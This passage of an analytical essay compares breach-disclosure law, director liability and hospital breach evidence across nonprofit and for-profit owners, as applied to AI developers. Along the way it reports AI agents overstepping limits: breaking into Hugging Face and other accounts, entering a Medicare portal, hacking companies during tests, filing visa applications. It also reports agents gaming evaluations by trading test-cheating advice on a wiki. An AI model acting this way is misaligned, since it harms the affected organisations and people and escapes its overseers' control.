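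The opposing argument is that most breaches start too far below the board for its control to matter. Engineers and middle managers make thousands of choices that affect security, usually without thinking of them as questions of mission. No OpenAI director chose to leave old software on the help forum, and no Anthropic trustee decided to put a source map in the Claude Code package. The responders who let the Hugging Face test continue were probably asking whether it was working properly, and may not have seen their decision as one about humanity.

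This objection seems right about the incidents so far, but boards can still affect small decisions. Directors choose the chief executive, approve the budget and decide what managers must report. They could ask every quarter how many systems run software with known flaws, and tie managers' bonuses to that number. Boards can do this under any legal structure, and an ordinary company's board with a worried audit committee might do it better than a foundation's board focused on grants.

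So control by a mission is most likely to make a difference with model weights, where the decisions are few and the losses to outsiders are largest. OpenAI could help outsiders check this by publishing the reasons for the two delays Kolter described, which would show whether the committee has ever held back a model because it might be stolen.

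## Which breach laws reach nonprofits and which reach companies

A board that learns of a breach may not tell anyone outside the company. The law mostly determines whether users, regulators or investors find out, and what the company then has to pay. Some relevant laws apply only to for-profit organisations or only to publicly traded companies, while others apply to anyone who holds the data or trains the model, including charities.

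### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices data security with its power to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company deceives its customers if it promises to encrypt their files and doesn't. Even without such a promise, it can treat them unfairly if its careless security causes substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid.

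The FTC can use this power against people, partnerships and corporations. govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a corporation as an organisation that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members". The definition includes organisations without shares, so a nonprofit isn't exempt merely because nobody owns it.

In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled that the FTC's power over a nonprofit corporation depends on the corporation's aims and results (*Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, OpenJurist). The FTC lost because the blood bank really was a charity. But nonprofit status alone does not protect an organisation. In 1999 the Supreme Court let the FTC proceed against a nonprofit association of California dentists because much of what it did made money for its members.

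A charity that trains its own models, such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is probably outside the FTC's jurisdiction. The OpenAI Foundation may be too. But the company that runs ChatGPT was organised for profit before and after the 2025 restructuring. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, even though a nonprofit controlled the company, and asked about ChatGPT's cache bug.

The FTC opened another inquiry in the summer of 2026, into OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety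 incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC could use those documents to compare what each company promised its customers with what it did.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Both companies are public benefit corporations, but their public purposes did not keep them out of the inquiry. The FTC has not accused either of breaking the law.

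The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it typically obtains an order that requires better security and regular outside assessments, often for twenty years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order. Such an order would cost a careless company much more over time than the investigation, and a true charity would not face one.

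### Californians' right to sue

Most people whose data leaks struggle to win compensation because they can't prove their losses. For some breaches, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets each affected Californian claim a minimum amount without proving any loss. The original range was $100 to $750 per person per incident, and an inflation adjustment in January 2025 raised it to $107 to $799.

The right applies only if the stolen data is of a listed kind, such as a name with a Social Security number, medical information or a fingerprint, or an email address with its password. The breach must also result from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security. A leaked conversation about a named user's diagnosis might qualify, but one about her divorce probably would not.

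Only a "business" can owe this money. The act defines a business as an entity that is run "for the profit or financial benefit" of its owners and passes a size test, such as having annual revenue of more than about $26.6 million. A public benefit corporation counts because it has shareholders who can profit, but an independent charity doesn't, however much data it holds.

As an exception, a nonprofit counts as a "business" if it controls or is controlled by one, shares its branding, and receives consumers' personal information from it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI Group and uses the OpenAI name, so it would count as a business if the company passed users' data to it. If the company doesn't, the Foundation has none of that data to leak, so the gap in the law matters mainly for a nonprofit that runs its own chatbot.

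The difference widened in January 2026, when new California regulations took effect that require larger businesses handling a lot of personal data to carry out annual cybersecurity audits. The biggest must certify their first audit by April 2028. These rules use the same definition of a business, so a nonprofit developer with equally sensitive records does not have to carry out the audits.

### A breach affecting one million Californians

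Suppose a company and an independent nonprofit each run a chatbot with poor security, and a thief steals the names and medical information of one million Californians from each.

If the case reaches judgment and the court finds that the company's security was unreasonable, the company owes between $107 million and $799 million. The court sets the amount after considering how serious the failure was, how long it lasted and how much the company can afford. The plaintiffs don't have to show that the thief used the data.

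The same people cannot claim the fixed minimum from the nonprofit. They can sue for losses they can prove, either for negligence or under an older California law that also requires nonprofits to maintain reasonable security. If 20,000 of them each proved a loss of $500, the nonprofit would owe $10 million, less than a tenth of the company's minimum. The other 980,000 would get nothing, even if strangers had read their medical records.

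In the earlier example, a company with $500 million to lose from a breach did best to spend about $35 million on security. If it also expected to owe the extra $107 million, its best spending would rise to about $39 million. If it instead expected to owe an extra $799 million, its best spending would be about $62 million, and the remaining risk of a breach would fall from 8.9% to 5.5%. The nonprofit's extra $10 million would barely change its security budget, so its users have to rely more on its directors' conscience.

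Companies rarely pay the full amount, because most cases settle. In 2022 T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million over a breach that affected about 76 million people nationwide, or less than $5 per person. Many companies' terms of service also require individual arbitration, which makes it hard to combine a million small claims. The threat is still considerable, because a company deciding whether to settle has to consider what a judge could award.

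### What a listed company must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If a company discovered an intrusion on 1 June 2026 and judged it material on Monday 22 June, its report would be due that Friday. Companies must decide without unreasonable delay, but a complicated investigation can easily take weeks.

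The report is public and must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It can omit technical details that would hamper the repair. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at a supplier can require a report.

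Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and, since November, Anthropic have to comply. OpenAI won't have to unless it lists its shares. The same incident may count as material at one company and not at another. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so a theft from Google DeepMind that cost $1 billion might not matter much to its investors. A similar theft would be harder to dismiss at Anthropic, which sells little besides its models. Companies are also supposed to consider damage to their reputation and customer relationships, which leaves room for argument.

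Investors can sue if a listed company misleads them about a security problem. In March 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed the private details of hundreds of thousands of users. It did not disclose the bug until the Wall Street Journal reported it that October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, later agreed to pay $350 million to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders, while the users' lawsuit settled for $7.5 million. The shareholders received far more because they could point to a fall in the share price.

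A stock market listing therefore gives a company a strong reason not to conceal a serious breach, and users can read what it tells investors. But the duty to inform investors protects users only when their interests match the shareholders'.

### Suing the directors

Shareholders can also sue the directors personally. They normally sue on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company rather than to shareholders or users. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a judge in the 1996 *Caremark* case described a claim for poor oversight as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

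To win, shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Directors act in bad faith if they make no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring a serious risk, or knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2021 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against Marriott's directors over a breach that had exposed the records of as many as 500 million hotel guests. The directors had received reports about cybersecurity and hired outside advisers, so the court would not infer bad faith just because their efforts had failed.

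The suit against the directors of SolarWinds, the hacked software company, had stronger facts, because the shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge still dismissed it, because the board had given the subject to a committee, and he considered a committee that does its job badly different from no oversight at all. He also distinguished between directors who let a company break the law and directors who misjudge a business risk. Meta's shareholders, who won a settlement from its directors, had an easier argument because they alleged that the board had let Meta violate an FTC order.

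Shareholders rarely know what a board discussed until they obtain its records. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records they can demand before suing. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, went further that year by letting listed companies block holders of less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. A company's choice of state may therefore affect its directors' legal exposure as much as whether it has a public purpose.

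Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At OpenAI Group, which remains private, shareholders still need 2% of the company to sue, a far larger stake than Anthropic's shareholders have needed since its listing.

A charity has no shareholders, so the state attorney general is usually the only outsider who can sue its directors for neglecting their duties; donors and users generally can't. The conditions that California and Delaware set for OpenAI in 2025 give their attorneys general more to enforce than they would have against most charities. Because an attorney general's job is to protect the public, the office considers a wider range of harms than a shareholder would. But if it lacks the staff to pursue a case, no private lawyer will bring the case on contingency instead.

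### Laws that apply whatever the legal form

The other main rules apply to both nonprofits and companies. The table lists what triggers each one and whom the organization must then notify.

| Law | What triggers it | Who must be told, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| California's breach-notice law | Someone obtains unencrypted personal information of a listed kind | The people affected, within 30 days of discovery |
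| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The regulator, within 72 hours; the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The state's emergency services office, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
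| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same kind of incident as in SB 53 | The state, within 72 hours, starting in 2027 |

Every US state has a breach-notice law. California's covers any group that does business there, "whether or not organized to operate at a profit". The state's privacy act defines a business more narrowly, so a charity that loses a million medical records must tell the people affected but does not owe them the act's fixed minimum damages. California has required notice within 30 days since January 2026; before that, it required notice without unreasonable delay.

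The GDPR covers far more data than laws that list specific sensitive items, because it protects any information about an identifiable person. It applies to companies, charities and public bodies. OpenAI was under nonprofit control in March 2023, when Italy's regulator cited the cache bug among its reasons for temporarily blocking ChatGPT. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches to regulators from 72 to 96 hours and dropping the duty to report lower-risk breaches to them.

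The AI Act goes beyond reporting by requiring providers of the most capable models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the hardware it runs on. This direct legal duty to protect model weights applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that it also applies wherever the provider is based. They note that EU lawmakers postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems in June 2026, but those are separate from the rules for the most capable models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of those models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

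SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers with revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, and face penalties of up to $1 million if they don't follow it. Low revenue could exempt a small nonprofit or a small company from those duties.

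### Incidents that fall between the definitions

These laws have done less than one might expect to reveal the incidents of 2026. Under SB 53, the main kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in 2027 but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the break-ins by AI models so far has clearly met that definition, and a shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that companies don't have to report. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying SB 53 to influence AI rules around the world.

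OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the break-in even under EU law. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

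The EU has still obtained information that American politicians could not. OpenAI's agents spent about two months in 2026 using a little-visited German wiki to swap advice on cheating in tests, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, though the Commission would not say when. Congressman Pat Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about incidents similar to the Hugging Face one.

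The White House has tried to fill the gap without a new statute. In October, after Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. It called disclosure "not optional" but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Officials then began designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

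By mid-November the task force had softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force advised agencies to limit liability for a year for companies that volunteered information. The details are uncertain because Emergent is a software vendor and its account relies on an unnamed official. But the reasoning is sensible, because a company will hesitate to report an incident to a government that may use the report to sue it. GovAI recommends trying something similar, along with compulsory reporting of near misses. However, a careless company could report a breach mainly to protect itself from the consequences.

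### Why users may never hear about stolen weights

Most of these laws would not require a developer to tell its users if someone stole a copy of a frontier model's weights, because the laws protect personal information and weights are not a set of personal records. European regulators have warned that some models contain personal data memorised in training, so the GDPR might apply in certain cases, though a developer could reasonably argue that it didn't.

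SB 53 explicitly covers the theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft the next day would have nothing to report under that provision until someone got hurt, and by then it might be impossible to prove which model the attacker had used. As far as anyone knows, thefts of frontier weights are rare enough that reporting all of them would not be much of a burden, though lawmakers may have wanted to spare the state many minor reports.

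The EU comes closest to requiring a report. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives developers five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. (The deadlines of two and 15 days in Nolan's article are for other kinds of incident.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to the code's security chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the code. The AI Office does not have to tell the public what it learns.

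A listed developer would have to tell investors about a material theft, so Anthropic's users might learn of stolen weights from a stock market filing. OpenAI's users would have no equivalent until OpenAI listed its shares. In this respect, a listing probably does more for openness than a public purpose does, because a company's mission seldom sets a deadline for disclosure.

Stolen research notes and source code fall even further outside these rules. Trade secret law lets the owner sue the thief but doesn't require the owner to tell anyone about the theft. Business customers may have negotiated a right to be told about intrusions, but free users almost certainly haven't.

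There is a fair argument for not notifying users about stolen weights, because they can do nothing about a stolen model, whereas they can change a stolen password. A prompt, confidential report to a government agency would be more useful, because the agency could warn likely targets and investigate the thief. This argument doesn't justify current US law, under which the developer may not have to tell the government either.

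### How long the public waited

The table applies these rules to five incidents described earlier. It gives two discovery dates for the Mixpanel theft because the supplier knew about it before OpenAI had a copy of the stolen data.

| Incident | Discovery | Public disclosure | Delay | Rule that governed disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum | By April 2023 | July 2024 | At least 15 months | Probably none |
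| Mixpanel | 9 November 2025 (Mixpanel); 25 November 2025 (OpenAI received the data) | 26 November 2025 | 17 days; 1 day | GDPR for people in Europe; probably no US notice law |
| Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | Between 1 September and 6 November 2026 | 5 to 15 weeks | Probably none |
| Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 day | Possibly the EU AI Act; not SB 53 |
| Medicare | Mid-August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | About 6 weeks | No clear duty on OpenAI |

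The judgements in the last column are tentative, since no court has ruled on any of these cases and the companies have not published all the facts. For instance, most US notice laws would cover the email addresses stolen from Mixpanel only if the thief also had the passwords. OpenAI said the passwords had not leaked, so it probably told its American users more than the law required.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face case on 21 July, a day after it realised that its models were responsible. The delay would be 24 days if counted from 27 June, when its staff linked suspicious activity to the test. The first account was also incomplete. A week later OpenAI added that the models had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other companies' services.

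OpenAI's agent got into an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August while reviewing older tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email the next day but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. On 24 September the government told the public that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The Australian government was therefore responsible for about two weeks of the delay, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

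OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Breach laws often set short deadlines to prevent this kind of delay. The GDPR, for example, lets an organisation send the regulator what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest later. But the GDPR puts the duty to report on the organisation responsible for the personal data, and in the Medicare case OpenAI was the intruder.

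Google, an ordinary listed company, did no better in a similar situation. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, according to Fischer and Presta. It disclosed the hacks only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

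## What other sectors show about ownership and breaches

Hospitals are the best place to check whether ownership alone changes how well an organisation protects data. Five AI developers are too few for a statistical comparison, but the United States has thousands of hospitals, owned by nonprofits, investors and governments, that do similar work and keep similar records. Since 2009, the same federal law has required all of them to report any breach that affects 500 or more people, and the health department publishes the reports.

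US health organisations reported 6,612 data breaches between October 2009 and December 2025, according to *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*. The reports add up to about 638 million people affected, nearly twice the US population, so many Americans must have had their records exposed more than once.

### Hospitals compared by owner

Larger hospitals are more likely to have reported a data breach. *Hospital Risk of Data Breaches* (Bai, Jiang and Flasher, 2017) compared 141 general hospitals that had reported a breach between 2009 and 2016 with 2,852 that had not. The breached hospitals had a median of 262 beds, against 134 for the others. About 16% of the major teaching hospitals had reported a breach, compared with 3% of the rest. The paper gave no result for ownership, but most large US teaching hospitals are nonprofit or public, so a simple count of breaches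 could make nonprofits look careless because of their size.

Several other studies did look at ownership. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals for nine years. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (Lee and Choi, 2021) examined general hospitals in California. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) studied ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. A smaller survey, *Assessing and Comparing Information Security in Swiss Hospitals*, scored hospitals' precautions instead of counting breaches.

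| Study | Sample | Result for ownership | Adjusted for size and teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angst and colleagues | Over 5,000 US hospitals, 2005–2013 | For-profit hospitals were likelier to be in a group whose breach risk rose steeply | Yes |
| Lee and Choi | 2,610 yearly records from California hospitals, 2012–2016 | Hospitals with a breach supplied 6% of nonprofits' records, 10% of investor-owned hospitals' and 14% of public hospitals' | No |
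| McGlave and colleagues | 4,531 US hospitals, 2016–2021 | Ransomware hit about 3.2% of nonprofits and 5.7% of the others | No |
| *Assessing and Comparing Information Security in Swiss Hospitals* | 51 hospitals, 2012 | Private hospitals scored highest on backups and separated networks, but the difference could be chance | No |

Gabriel and colleagues also included ownership in a 2018 analysis of the federal breach reports, alongside hospital size, region and type. They highlighted associations with hospital type and size.

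The Californian figures favour nonprofits, but they rest on only 31 reported breaches. Teaching hospitals supplied 61% of the records in the breached group and 7% in the other group. Lee and Choi did not separate the effect of teaching from that of ownership, because they were studying what happened to hospitals after a breach. Public hospitals did worst, and they have no shareholders either, which suggests that having no shareholders is not enough to keep data safe. However, California's public hospitals include the state university's large medical centres, which may explain their poor result.

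The ransomware figures come from a larger sample and a more modern kind of attack, but McGlave and colleagues compared only one characteristic at a time. Attacked hospitals were more often in cities, and so are investor-owned hospitals, which could account for some of the gap. Attacked hospitals also had higher revenue, so if nonprofits are larger on average than investor-owned hospitals, adjusting for size would widen the gap.

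McGlave and colleagues describe the hospitals that were not nonprofits as for-profit or government-owned, and these made up only about 14% of their sample. That share seems low, because Angst and colleagues classed about a fifth of US hospitals as for-profit alone. McGlave and colleagues may have counted public hospitals as nonprofits, in which case their study compares for-profit hospitals with all others.

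The Swiss result is the weakest. The researchers tested seven groups of precautions and found one difference so large that chance would produce it only one time in fifty. Across seven independent tests, chance would produce at least one result that strong about one time in eight. After the researchers applied the usual correction for this, the difference was no longer significant.

### The one result that survives adjustment

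Only Angst and colleagues report a clear ownership effect after accounting for both size and teaching status. They thought that some hospitals build security into their daily work, while others buy it mainly for show. Nobody can observe this directly, so they used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. After 2006, the risk was roughly level in one group and rose steeply in the other, which they took to be the hospitals that bought security for show.

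They then checked which kinds of hospital tended to fall into the second group. A for-profit hospital had about 83 times the odds of being in it compared with a nonprofit of the same bed count, teaching status, age, religious affiliation, chain size and tendency to adopt new technology. That estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about six to more than a thousand, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size.

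Their explanation is that for-profit hospitals have to show owners a quick return, which careful security work doesn't produce. This fits the economists' theory that owners who can keep the savings will cut quality that customers can't see. But the model used data only on breaches. A group of hospitals with rising risk might have had old equipment or attracted more skilled criminals, even if their security measures weren't just for show.

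The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches is a bigger problem. When a chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital it owned, reasoning that most chains keep a shared index of patients. An earlier study that used the same databases without this rule found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues counted 515. Their yearly total rises from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then falls to 37 in 2007, which looks more like breaches at a few large chains than 200 separate failures. They adjusted for chain size, but that may not fully solve the problem if breaches in one year at a single for-profit chain account for dozens of their cases.

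The result also applies to fewer hospitals than it might seem. By 2013, the model's estimate of yearly breach risk was about 38 percentage points higher in the rising-risk group than in the other. Only 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so the rising-risk group probably contained no more than about one hospital in twenty. About one hospital in five was for-profit, so most for-profit hospitals must have been in the safer group. Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*, summarise the finding without this qualification, saying that for-profit hospitals are more likely to have a breach.

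Religious hospitals in the study had about twice the odds of being in the rising group, though this result was only just statistically significant. Angst and colleagues had predicted it because they expected hospitals devoted to serving the poor to treat computers as secondary. Teaching hospitals did better than they expected, perhaps because research and training depend on good computer systems. A strong mission may therefore improve security if the work depends on it, but may otherwise draw attention away from it.

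### Why breach counts can mislead

Larger hospitals hold more records and employ more people who can lose them. Dolezel and colleagues modelled breaches across 1,032 US counties in 2022 and found that the amount of inpatient work was the strongest predictor of a breach, but they didn't include ownership in the model.

A large hospital can look riskier or safer than small ones, depending on whether breaches are counted per hospital or per patient. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 beds has a 10% chance of a breach each year, while ten hospitals with 100 beds have a 2% chance each. The large hospital is five times as likely to have a breach as each small one, but the small ones together care for the same number of patients and would average twice as many breaches. A study that compares organisations will therefore make whichever type of owner runs the smaller ones look safer, unless it adjusts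 for size.

Better detection also produces more reports. At the start of the period Angst and colleagues studied, each extra type of security technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a reported breach. They checked whether hospitals were buying more technology after an incident, but the timing did not support this. They suggest that a reputation for strong security attracts hackers. A simpler explanation is that hospitals with intrusion detection notice breaches that other hospitals miss and therefore don't report.

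Ownership is also hard to separate from other differences between hospitals, because hospitals aren't randomly assigned to owners. Investors choose which hospitals to buy, often considering how many local patients have good insurance, while churches, universities and counties founded many of the others for different reasons. Adjusting for number of beds and teaching status helps, but a study can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

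The best available test would be to follow hospitals that change owners and compare their security before and after. Angst and colleagues found few such hospitals and averaged each one's ownership over the whole period, so a hospital that was for-profit for six years out of nine counted as two-thirds for-profit. *Beyond the click*, which asks whether tracking software on hospital websites leads to breaches, compares each hospital with itself over time. This controls for many hidden differences between hospitals, but it can't show the effect of ownership unless the owner changes. Some buyers replace the managers and the computer systems in the same month, so even a study of sales would have to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of ownership.

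Most of these data also come from a period with different security problems. In the Californian study, theft accounted for two-thirds of the breached hospitals' records and hacking for 12%. Data were most often lost from desktop or laptop computers. Over the longer period to 2025, hacking and other computer incidents made up 55% of all reported health breaches. The ownership type that is better at securing laptops may not be better at keeping skilled intruders out of a network.

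So the hospital evidence leans slightly against for-profit ownership. I wouldn't claim more than that, because the evidence is one adjusted result with an odd counting method and two unadjusted comparisons.

### What nonprofits spend on security

Good figures on security budgets by type of owner are scarce. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) cites a 2015 survey in which healthcare organisations and government bodies spent 4% to 6% of their computing budgets on security, while financial companies spent 7% to 9%. The survey figures compare sectors rather than types of owner, and percentages don't show how much money is available. Six per cent of the computing budget pays for a security department at a bank but may not pay for one specialist at a small clinic.

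The credit rating agency Fitch has said that protection against cyberattacks costs nonprofit hospitals more and that the health sector as a whole probably spends too little on it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cyber risk mitigation adds cost pressures to not for profit hospitals*. This is a credit analyst's judgement, not a measurement of what hospitals buy.

The British government's annual cybersecurity survey covers both charities and businesses. In 2024, 63% of charities said their senior managers treated cybersecurity as a high priority, compared with 75% of businesses. Yet only 32% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 50% of businesses. This is probably because many charities are tiny and some would not have noticed an attack. Among charities with an income of at least £500,000, 66% reported a breach or attack, close to the 70% for medium-sized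 businesses. Most of the gap in reported breaches seems to disappear among charities and businesses of similar size.

### Listed companies

A fair test of the effect of stock market listing would compare listed and private companies in the same industry, but private companies disclose too little to make this easy. The closest hospital study is Choi and Johnson's, which used BitSight security ratings to compare 588 hospitals with 971 of the largest listed US companies. BitSight examines organisations' security from the outside and scores it from 250 to 900, much like a credit score.

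In 2014 the listed companies had an average rating of 613, compared with 592 for the hospitals. By 2019 the companies averaged 647 and the hospitals 637, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, though hospitals still did worse on a narrower measure of infected computers. Among the hospitals, a rating ten points higher was associated with about 6% lower odds of a breach, so the remaining ten-point gap is small even if it is real.

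The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of being publicly listed, because the two groups differ in size, industry and the data they hold, and some hospitals belong to listed chains. Choi and Johnson also selected 257 of the 588 hospitals because they had suffered a breach, and chose the rest to resemble them, so a typical hospital might have scored higher.

### Microsoft and the Internet Archive

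Two technology organisations with very different resources show more of the detail that statistics leave out.

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too.

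The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major incidents for the US government, concluded in an April 2024 review that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had not automated it. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, with the help of detailed activity logs for which Microsoft charged extra. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had got the key, and it left a mistaken public explanation uncorrected for months.

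The board blamed a corporate culture at Microsoft that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. Microsoft could afford to spend more on security, since it had recently reported more than $20 billion a year in revenue from selling security products. Investors also applied little pressure. Microsoft's shares rose by more than half in 2023, mostly because of enthusiasm about AI.

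Microsoft began a company-wide security programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the review. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Microsoft also gave customers more logs at no extra charge. By September 2024, it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme.

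No charity could respond on that scale. But Microsoft made its largest changes after a public investigation by the US government, which was also a major customer and so applied a different kind of pressure than shareholders do. In January 2025, the government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had run the investigation.

The Internet Archive is a nonprofit in San Francisco that preserves old web pages and lends scanned books, on a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. In the autumn of 2024, someone stole its user database, which included email addresses, screen names and scrambled passwords for about 31 million accounts. The Archive had protected the passwords well by scrambling them with a method that makes them slow to guess.

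The person who claimed responsibility told the news site BleepingComputer that the theft began with a configuration file on a development server. The file contained an access token and had been open to outsiders since at least December 2022. The intruder used the token to access the Archive's source code, which contained more credentials, including some for the user database. Much of this comes from the intruder, and the Archive has not published a full account.

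On 20 October, eleven days after the breach became public, someone sent messages from the Archive's support system using another token that the organisation had not replaced. The sender claimed access to more than 800,000 support requests. The Archive's staff were overstretched by then. Other attackers were flooding the site with traffic, and the organisation was fighting expensive copyright lawsuits.

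Both organisations left old credentials working for too long, although one had thousands of times the other's money. Replacing a token takes minutes once somebody knows it needs replacing. A bigger budget would have helped the Archive pay for software that finds exposed tokens and for people to act on the warnings. Microsoft could afford both but still went two years without replacing its keys because doing so had become inconvenient.

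These two cases suggest that neither a public purpose nor a large budget is enough to prevent a breach. But two cases that are well known because they went badly don't show whether a typical nonprofit is more careless than a typical listed company.

### What breaches cost shareholders

If shareholders lost enough money from a breach, other companies would probably take notice. Yahoo's shareholders suffered a measurable loss. In 2016, while selling its internet business to Verizon, Yahoo disclosed two very large thefts of user data. In February 2017, Verizon cut the price by $350 million, or about 7%.

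In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a free component for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax, a listed company that keeps credit records, failed to install the fix on one of its systems. From May to July, hackers used the flaw to take the records of about 147 million people. Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value within days after it announced the breach. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by regulators and consumers.

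Yahoo's loss evidently did not make Equifax careful enough. It may have made other companies more careful without anyone noticing, since a company that installed the fix in time would not have made the news. Equifax's own loss had a clearer effect, as the company replaced its chief executive and committed more than $1 billion to technology and security. But its shares were back above their pre-breach price by early 2020, so investors who kept them recovered their losses. Most of the people whose records Equifax exposed had never chosen to be its customers and could not take their business elsewhere.

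Hospitals may lose even less. Lee and Choi found no significant fall in hospitals' productivity in the three years after a breach, though their sample was too small to rule out a modest loss. They concluded that patients kept coming. Whoever owns it, a hospital that expects its patients to stay has less reason to spend money on preventing the next breach. Lee and Choi also knew of no law that makes nonprofits disclose breaches in their financial statements, although hospitals still have to report large ones to the health department.

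### How far this applies to AI companies

Of these findings, the one about size applies most easily to AI companies. Anyone who compares OpenAI with a smaller rival has to account for OpenAI's number of users before blaming or crediting nonprofit control. They also have to account for detection, because OpenAI's detailed reports in 2026 partly reflect how closely it looked.

Like organizations in other sectors, AI companies leave old credentials in place, install fixes late and trust suppliers too much. The Microsoft case suggests that even a very rich developer can make these mistakes for years.

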